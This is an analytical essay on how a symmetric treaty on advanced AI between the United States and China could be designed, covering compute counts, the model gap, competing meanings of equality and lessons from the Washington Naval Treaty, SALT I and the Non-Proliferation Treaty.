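# Symmetric treaties on advanced AI between great powers: how they could be designed and what stands in the way

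## Advanced AI, compute and the idea of a treaty

A symmetric treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give every member state the same rights and duties in developing the technology. The most likely parties are the United States and China, perhaps with the United Kingdom and others. Its aim would be to stop any party from gaining a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. No such treaty exists, and formal talks have only just begun. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and had reportedly reached an oral understanding on military AI.

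The idea of a treaty on advanced AI belongs to the tradition of arms control. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, defines arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it breaks out, or lowers the political and economic costs of preparing for it. The parties can remain rivals, provided that both want to avoid the same outcome. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case in which a shared danger led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. AI fits this tradition less well than missiles do because it is also a commercial product. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes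 that frontier models may come to support a substantial part of all economic activity. A limit on them could therefore cost a country far more than a limit on warheads.

Each government fears both the technology and the other's lead in it. Much of the fear of the technology concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on course to learn how to control such a system before they build one. It cites a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yet a government that slows down alone gives its rival time to catch up or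 pull ahead. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in the United States and China backing away from stricter rules for this reason. Senior members of the US Congress warned of ceding ground to China, and some in the Chinese debate held that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, who writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

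States in this position have little reason to accept limits based on trust alone, so proposals for a treaty rely heavily on verification, the means by which one party gains confidence that another is complying. Baker and colleagues limit their study to AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, reasoning that inspectors could oversee activity of that size without intruding on smaller users. They also caution that proving a party has followed a technical rule does not show that the rule removes the danger, and this applies to any treaty. The choice of what to count is therefore important, and it depends on how developers build these systems.

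### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. It consists mainly of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights. Engineers write the software that sets the weights, rather than writing the weights themselves. During training, the software gives the model an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. The resulting model works, but its makers cannot tell from the weights why it made a particular choice, and they cannot give it a chosen goal by editing them. Much of Scher and colleagues' concern about superintelligence starts from these limits.

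Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the internet. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower material, such as expert answers or problems it is rewarded for solving. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American start-ups, divide their combined computing power. Post-training's share was about 5 per cent in early 2024 and was on course to reach 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's was on course to fall from 67 per cent to 7. A treaty that monitored only huge pre-training runs would now miss most of what these companies do with their chips.

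Inference is the running of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Its cost grows with the number of users, while training a model costs a country the same however many users it has. Abecassis and colleagues consider this the main reason mid-sized economies cannot keep up on their own. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. The same chips can often be used for both training and inference, so a count of chips shows what their owner could train but not what the owner is using them for.

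### Why treaty proposals count chips

Developing AI takes data, algorithms, people to devise the algorithms, and compute, which is the computing power used to train and run AI. A treaty could in principle restrict any of these inputs.

Data would be hard to ration, since most of what goes into pre-training is public. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and Qian writes that laboratories in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. The data that experts write or label for post-training is scarcer and privately held, but it is easy to copy. Algorithms are ideas, which researchers take with them when they change jobs.

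Scher and colleagues consider limits on training practical to verify because chips are expensive, specialised physical objects and frontier development needs thousands of them. A large collection of chips is also hard to overlook. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. It held 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A treaty body could therefore start counting chips at the factory.

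Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same number of chips each year. According to Stanford's report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data. A fixed ceiling on compute would therefore permit increasingly capable models unless the parties lowered the ceiling or also restricted research.

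### The units of compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that the chips perform during the run. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled the American industry in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros.

A stock of chips needs a different unit, one that measures speed, because the total number of operations depends on how long the chips run. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing the highest number of operations per second that a chip can perform in a low-precision, 8-bit format by the same figure for the H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents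 could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training. At full speed, a single chip would need about 127 years to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. Ten thousand chips running at half their top speed, a more realistic rate, would need a little over nine days. A limit on the number of chips in one place therefore limits what their owner can train in a given time, but a violator can make up for a shortage of chips by running them for months.

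The H100-equivalent is based on peak speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. Negotiators would meet this problem early, because two countries with equal counts could have quite unequal capacity to run AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

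### Who holds the compute

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute by every available count. In a November 2025 memo from a group that includes Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues put the US share at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The US and Chinese figures match those in Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters as of May 2025.

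That database captures only part of the world's chips. The memo's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries, or about 1.4 million together. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The dates may differ somewhat, but the gap is so wide that most chips must be missing from the cluster figures. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in particular as lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

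Newer estimates based on sales and trade put China's share lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported from customs and production data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner and gives China a still smaller share. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70 per cent and Google alone about a quarter.

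Smuggling explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent, because the count by owner excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of everything China had. Adding the median to the legal holdings brings the Chinese share to about 8 per cent. Neither count measures how much compute Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. For a treaty, the width of the smuggling estimate is more troubling than its median, because a treaty body would have to know the number of smuggled chips much more precisely than the best outside analysts, who cannot estimate it within a factor of five.

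Figures for the United Kingdom are rougher. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* puts the country's share of the world's computing power at about 3 per cent, or around 1.8 gigawatts, but this covers all computing, not just AI chips. In the cluster data, the G7 countries other than the United States together have less than 6 per cent of the 1.4 million, so Britain's share must also be below 6 per cent. The institute concludes that the country should not try to compete in training frontier models.

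These shares will change. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips less than a year old account for more than half of the computing power ever sold, so a chip register that was a year out of date would miss most of the total. China's position may also weaken. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

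### The American lead in models

The United States' lead over China is much narrower in models than in chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Government testers report similar figures but disagree about the trend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which reported the result, said that the agency probably had a political agenda and that an independent index showed a steady gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was shrinking. Its July 2026 study of cyber tasks put the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can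 download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The latest estimate is from the end of November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM 5.3, a leading Chinese model, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article predicts that the gap will grow, possibly to nine months, as Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies make it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

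Some sources claim near parity. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford's 2026 index called the gap "effectively closed" and gave the best American model a lead of only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at around 3 per cent in October. Such percentages depend on the scale used. On another widely used index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scored 65 points in late November and the best Chinese model 47. Months are a more useful measure for a treaty, because the parties need to know how soon the one behind could catch up if the one ahead stopped. The best-supported figure is a lag of six to eight months, which is consistent with Scher and colleagues' judgement that an American pause without China would gain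 about six months.

Such a lead may not be large enough for Washington to feel safe slowing down. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and existing policies suggested that a larger lead would always be better. Qian regards this as a problem of perception more than capability, since American officials and commentators still describe China as about to catch up, even though repeated evaluations over the past year have shown its models behind.

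## What equality can mean between unequal powers

A treaty with identical terms for the United States and China would affect them differently, because the United States is well ahead in compute and somewhat ahead in models. Each country's gains and losses would depend on what the negotiators chose to make equal, and there are five main candidates.

Equal rules apply the same prohibitions and procedures to every party, however much compute it owns. Examples are a ban on training runs above a certain number of FLOP and a duty to report every large data centre. Equal ceilings cap each party's total holdings at the same amount, measured for example in H100-equivalents. Equal cuts require each party to give up the same percentage of what it has, which is zero in the case of a freeze.

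Equal capability means that the parties end up with equally powerful AI systems, even if they need different terms to get there. Equal rights of inspection and voting mean that each party may check the others' compliance on the same terms and has the same say when the treaty body sets a limit or settles a dispute.

Two governments could both call for an equal treaty and mean terms that exclude each other. A simple example shows where the conflicts lie.

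### Seventy-five units against fifteen

Suppose one state has 75 units of compute and another has 15, where each unit is one per cent of the world's AI compute. Abecassis and colleagues give these shares for the United States and China.

| Rule | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 75 | 15 | The ratio stays at 5:1 |
| Cut of 20 per cent each | 60 | 12 | The ratio stays at 5:1 |
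| Common ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | The leader gives up 60 units, the follower none |
| Common ceiling of 75 | 75 | 15, rising to 75 | The follower may grow fivefold |
| Common cap on each training run | 75 | 15 | The leader can carry out five times as many runs |

Equal percentage cuts leave two states with equal stocks only if they started out equal, because the cuts do not change the ratio between the stocks. If the leader has 75 units and the follower has 15, an 80 per cent cut brings the leader down to 15 but leaves the follower with 3. A ceiling low enough to bind both states would make their stocks equal, but it would require a larger percentage cut from the leader.

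Each side could also describe the same cut as unfair to itself. A 20 per cent cut takes 15 units from the leader, as many as the follower owns in total, and only 3 from the follower. The leader's negotiators would object that they were giving up more units, and the follower's would object that the ratio between the two sides had not changed.

A common ceiling of 75 would not require the leader to give up any of its current stock, but it would stop the leader from growing. If the follower's stock of 15 doubled every year, it would reach 30 after one year, 60 after two and 75 after about 28 months. With Epoch AI's later shares of 72 and 10 per cent, the follower would need about 34 months to catch up. A lower ceiling would shorten the wait but require the leader to cut its stock. With a ceiling of 30, the leader would give up 45 units and the follower would draw level within a year. If the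 ceiling instead rose at the same rate as the follower's stock, and the leader kept up with the ceiling, the ratio would stay at 5:1.

A treaty could set the same cap on each side's training runs, an equal rule that does not change how much compute each side has. Suppose no run may use more than one unit of compute for one month. The follower can carry out 15 runs at a time and the leader 75. Neither may train a larger model than the other, but the leader can try five times as many designs and keep the best one. It could also match the follower's 15 runs and use its other 60 units for inference, to run many more copies of the finished model.

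None of these rules guarantees equal capability. Equal stocks of chips would leave the American lead in methods in place, at least at first. To equalise the models themselves, the leader would have to share its methods or wait for the follower. Plan A, a scenario that the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a version of this. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, the United States and China set one ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. Companies still train the models, in data centres that both governments monitor, and the models are available to everyone in the world. The forecasters think China would accept because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

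States may remain unequal under a capability ceiling even though their best permitted models are equal. With identical models, a state with 75 units of computing power can run five times as many copies as a state with 15. If AI systems come to do much of a country's research or fight in its wars, the number of copies could matter as much as the quality of each. Negotiators who want equal capability would therefore have to decide whether they mean the power of one model or the total work a country's models can do.

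### Equal inspectors and equal votes

Inspection rights raise a similar difficulty. If every unit of compute in the example sat in its own data centre, the leader would have 75 sites and the follower 15. If each side were allowed 15 visits a year, the leader could inspect all of the follower's sites, but the follower could inspect only one in five of the leader's. Equal coverage would require five times as many visits to the leader, so the negotiators would have to choose between an equal number of inspections and an equal chance of detecting cheating.

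Voting is harder still with only two main parties. If each has one vote, each has a veto, and the treaty body can tighten or relax a limit only when both agree. If votes were proportional to compute, the leader would have 83 per cent of them. Adding other states would break ties, but either power could then be outvoted. The council that some proposals envisage faces this problem.

Plan A has detailed terms for mutual inspection but almost none for joint decisions. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that such a treaty leaves each dispute to whoever has more bargaining power,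 which is what states usually sign agreements to avoid. It adds that the gap is probably not an accident, because any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote.

A member of the Plan A team replied that the scheme would still improve on the present situation and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure. This is a reasonable defence of transparency, but it does not answer the objection about equality, because two states with identical rights to look into each other's data centres can still have very unequal influence over what happens next.

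### The Washington Naval Treaty

Past negotiators combined these kinds of equality in different ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal ceilings but equal rules. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (the largest warships other than aircraft carriers), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The first three limits give the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is known.

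The limits on a single ship, however, were the same for all five powers. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. If every ship were the maximum size, the United States could keep 15, Japan nine and France five. A common cap on training runs, combined with unequal stocks of chips, would work the same way.

Japan had reasons to accept the lower figure. According to the Wikipedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, it entered the talks with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States and a gross domestic product 18 per cent as large, so a ratio of 60 per cent was generous compared with what it could have achieved in an open race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that in return for limits on Japan, the Americans would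 have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific. Katō's chief naval aide agreed that American industry could outbuild Japan indefinitely but drew the opposite conclusion, that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for a war it could not avoid.

In the treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii, so an American fleet operating near Japan would have had no strong new base nearby. Japan could thus accept a lower limit on ships and still have a better position in the waters it cared about most.

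The ratio still became a grievance. In 1934 Japan asked for equal ceilings for the largest navies, and Britain and the United States refused. That December Japan gave the two years' notice by which any party could end the treaty for all of them, and it lapsed at the end of 1936. The case shows that a ratio one government accepts as a bargain can look like an insult to its successors. It does not prove that unequal ceilings are bound to fail, because many things besides the ratio drove Japanese policy by then.

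### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

Fifty years after the naval treaty, the United States accepted a lower number of missile launchers than the Soviet Union in the Interim Agreement of May 1972. The agreement, produced by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze both countries' launchers for five years. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the SALT I agreements were the first to limit the two countries' nuclear weapons systems.

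The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits on silos for intercontinental missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The United States could also have up to 710 submarine launch tubes on 44 modern boats, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. But the United States already had 656 tubes and the Soviet Union 740, and each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added beyond those. The silos and existing tubes add up to 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, so the Soviet Union had 38 per cent more.

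The imbalance reflected what each side had been building. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, while the Americans had concentrated on fitting each missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Counting launchers therefore captured only the Soviet advantage. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* adds that the two countries differed in their forces and their commitments abroad, which made overall equivalence hard to define.

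A freeze also restricts the side that is building faster more than the other. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently internal American government briefing material, defends the agreement on this ground. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. Apart from the new multiple warheads, the United States had no active programme for submarine missiles when the talks began and could not expect its next generation before 1978. On this reading, the United States gave up very little and stopped a Soviet programme already under way.

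Congress approved the agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which included an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Nixon administration supported the amendment, according to the magazine article *The Aftermath of SALT*. SALT II, signed in 1979, met this request by giving both countries the same ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250. New START also set equal limits in 2010.

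American legislators insisted on equal numbers even though the government had a reasonable argument that unequal ones left the country no weaker. An AI treaty would invite the same dispute, because compute is the easiest thing to count but much of a country's strength in AI comes from other things. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists fields in which China leads the United States, including electricity, industrial robots, batteries and drones. Experts could argue that these strengths offset a lower ceiling on Chinese chips, or that better algorithms offset a lower ceiling on American ones. The Jackson amendment suggests that such arguments may persuade negotiators but still fail in a legislature.

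### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets different duties for two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. They may keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

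In Article VI, the members also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the article sets no numerical target or deadline. This is the nuclear-weapon states' main promise in return for their privilege. The preamble of the 1972 missile freeze, as printed in *1972 SALT I*, cites this article, so the two largest nuclear powers presented their bargain partly as an obligation to other countries.

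A treaty between the United States and China could be symmetric for the two of them and resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the rest of the world, even if its rules were the same for every country. Suppose all countries agreed to train no new model above a certain size. Countries that had already trained such models could go on using them, while the others would never be allowed to catch up. The date of signature would divide the members, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

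In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues explain why countries outside the leading pair would object. A country that adopts foreign AI depends on suppliers who can cut off the service, hold back the best systems or copy sensitive data. It could limit its use of foreign AI to avoid this dependence, but it could then fall behind economically and militarily. The United Kingdom belongs to the privileged group in the nuclear treaty but would probably belong to the other group in a treaty that sorted countries by their chips, a change it would find uncomfortable.

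### How the same rule can cost one side more

A treaty can have a single class of member and still burden its members unequally. A ceiling of 75 units stops the leader's growth from the first day but does not constrain the follower until more than two years later. A cap on training runs likewise affects only the states that can reach it. Scher and colleagues, who propose strict limits on training for all parties, acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead.

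A freeze preserves the leader's proportional advantage, but what each country gives up also depends on what it was about to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of American GDP. A freeze would leave much of that investment unused. In AI, the United States is therefore in the position the Soviet Union held in 1972, with more under construction than its rival. The Carnegie Endowment also considers the American lead fragile, because shortages of grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition hold back new data centres while China tries to close the gap. If that is right, a freeze would be worth more to Washington the longer it expected those obstacles to last.

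Inspection at least partly reverses the burden, because equal rights of inspection would require a larger political change in Beijing than in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China's government is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure of military work and outside limits on the Communist Party's discretion. An inspector at an American company's data centre would ask for access similar to what courts and regulators already demand, while the same visit in China would set a precedent for outside scrutiny of the state.

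Inspection also has drawbacks for the United States. Scher and colleagues concede that their scheme risks leaking sensitive information, and the state with the better methods has more to lose from a leak. Friedman adds that American data centres are private property and that Congress, the courts and the individual states all have some say over them, so a president would find it harder than a Chinese leader to order companies to comply. Equal duties would therefore be hardest for China where they require openness and for the United States where they require control over industry.

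These losses do not simply cancel out, because a lost data centre, a leaked algorithm and a weakened party cannot be measured in a common unit. Each side will probably value its own concessions more highly than the other does.

### China's principle of equal rights

China's stated position starts from equal rights. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, declares that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and condemns "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The last phrase describes American controls on chip exports without naming them.

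Later Chinese statements have kept and extended the principle. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Ma asked for equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits at the United Nations in September 2025. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesman who, in September 2026, linked the AI dialogue with Washington to relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

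Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) reports that the same spokesman went further in October, saying that every country should obtain the underlying capability to develop AI independently. He was asking for the means to develop AI as well as permission to do so. In November, after reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, a spokeswoman repeated the objection to ideological lines and closed circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

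In the example, the principle fits equal rules and equal votes well. It also fits a common ceiling of 75, since both states could build up to that level. It fits a freeze at 75 and 15 badly, because the follower would lose the right to develop what the leader already has. Chinese officials have not demanded equal stocks in these statements, and the 2023 initiative does not mention a right for states to inspect each other. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not specify who would review it. Beijing has therefore described the equality it wants in access and decisions, but has not yet made a matching offer on openness.

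The United States is openly pursuing inequality. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI and that access to chips matters most for doing so. AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reported in November 2026 that Washington had just tightened its export rules to also target Chinese companies that rent American-designed chips abroad.

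A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed that the American and Chinese presidents sign a conditional treaty that would limit AI only when a model came close to posing a global threat. A network of national AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would enforce those judgements by controlling compute. These controls would apply equally to both countries and replace the hardware controls that the United States now imposes by itself.

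Equal terms could still mean several things. A shared test for dangerous models would apply equally to both sides and leave the 5:1 ratio unchanged. If Washington also lifted its export controls, both the follower and the leader could buy chips, and the ratio might move either way. If Washington signed a common ceiling of 75 but kept the controls, the follower would be allowed to reach 75 but could not get the chips to do so. The 28-month calculation assumes that the follower's stock can double every year, which is doubtful while Huawei's output remains so far below Nvidia's. Whether an equal ceiling is equal in practice therefore depends on export controls. Giving them up would be a large concession for Washington, because it can apply them without Beijing's consent and would be exchanging them for promises that it has to verify.

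### Which kinds of equality fit together

Equal rules, equal access for inspectors and an equal vote are compatible with any division of compute, because they govern how the parties behave, not how much they own. A treaty could include all three and leave the stocks at 75 and 15. This is the easiest combination to write down, and the Washington treaty's common limits on ships are a precedent for part of it. Its weakness is that the follower would accept inspection and still have only a fifth of the leader's compute.

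For the stocks themselves, the parties have to choose between equal percentage cuts, which preserve the ratio between the two sides, and equal ceilings, which bring them level. A treaty can have both only in sequence. The leader could stop at 75 while the follower grew to the same level, and both would then make equal cuts. Such a treaty would satisfy China's principle and meet Congress's 1972 demand for equal numbers. But the United States would lose its lead in compute within a few years, and parity also leaves less time to respond if the other side cheats.

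Equal capability is the hardest kind of equality to promise, because it depends on methods that counting chips doesn't measure. A cap on model capabilities could make each side's best model equally capable, if the leader waited at the cap for the months the follower needed to reach it. Making the two countries equally capable overall would also require roughly equal compute.

Friedman doubts that any arrangement would satisfy both governments. He argues that Washington would find parity unacceptable and that Beijing would see a preserved American advantage as containment. If he is right on both points, any acceptable ratio would have to lie between 5:1 and 1:1. The naval treaty's ratio of 5:3 would give the leader 75 units and the follower 45, three times what the follower has now. If the follower doubled its total every year, it would reach 45 in about 19 months. The totals would be unequal,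 but the rules, inspections and votes could still be the same for both. Japan accepted such terms for twelve years before it gave notice to terminate the treaty.

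## Decisive advantage and the time left to answer a breach

The most dangerous way to cheat on such a treaty is a breakout, a secret advance aimed at a decisive advantage. A compliant state's response window is the time it has to detect a breakout and respond before it is too late. How long that window needs to be depends on what a lead in AI would let a state do, and specialists disagree about this.

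### From world domination to nuclear deterrence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are sufficient "to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Katja Grace summarises his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for readers of the book. A project gains such an advantage if its lead over the next project becomes wide enough. Leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead. If AI speeds up its own development, a project that starts only slightly late may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

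States could fear an advantage that falls far short of world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes two levels of danger. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave other states at the owner's mercy. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counts only the higher level as decisive, arguing that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Between the United States and China, the dispute is therefore largely about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

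### How a lead could become decisive

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage". Later writers have tried to explain how it could do so against a nuclear-armed country. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an attacker would need to find the submarines and mobile launchers that normally survive a first strike, guide its own missiles more precisely, and shoot down most of the missiles fired in return. AI could help by speeding up military research and making large space systems, such as networks of surveillance satellites, much cheaper. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. States with weaker AI would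 then struggle to build countermeasures fast enough.

Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The class should stay in service until late in the century. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A navy's newest submarine could then be easy to track by the time it first went to sea.

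Forethought describes a way the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Its economy could grow so much faster than the others that it eventually became larger than all of them combined. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it matters less for a treaty that has to survive its first few years.

### Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To escape retaliation, an attacker would need either a near-perfect defence or a strike that destroyed every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse such a strike. Even a superintelligent planner could not give leaders a reliable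 estimate of its chance of success.

The defender also has many cheap options. It can deploy more decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Fearon also doubts that economic growth would help the attacker. North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion.

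Fearon concedes that the first state to use advanced AI on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival valued less than survival, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also admits that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military networks could greatly strengthen conventional attacks, at least in the short run. A government might well think it worth cheating on a treaty to gain these subnuclear advantages.

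A second argument is that a wide lead is unlikely to arise. In a contribution to Grace's notes, the researcher Paul Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate others. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A superpower starts with far more resources, so his figure does not apply to states. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind. Spying would help a rival stay close. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that leaks and spying run at human speed, so if the leader's research became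 100 times as fast, its secrets would not reach other countries 100 times as quickly.

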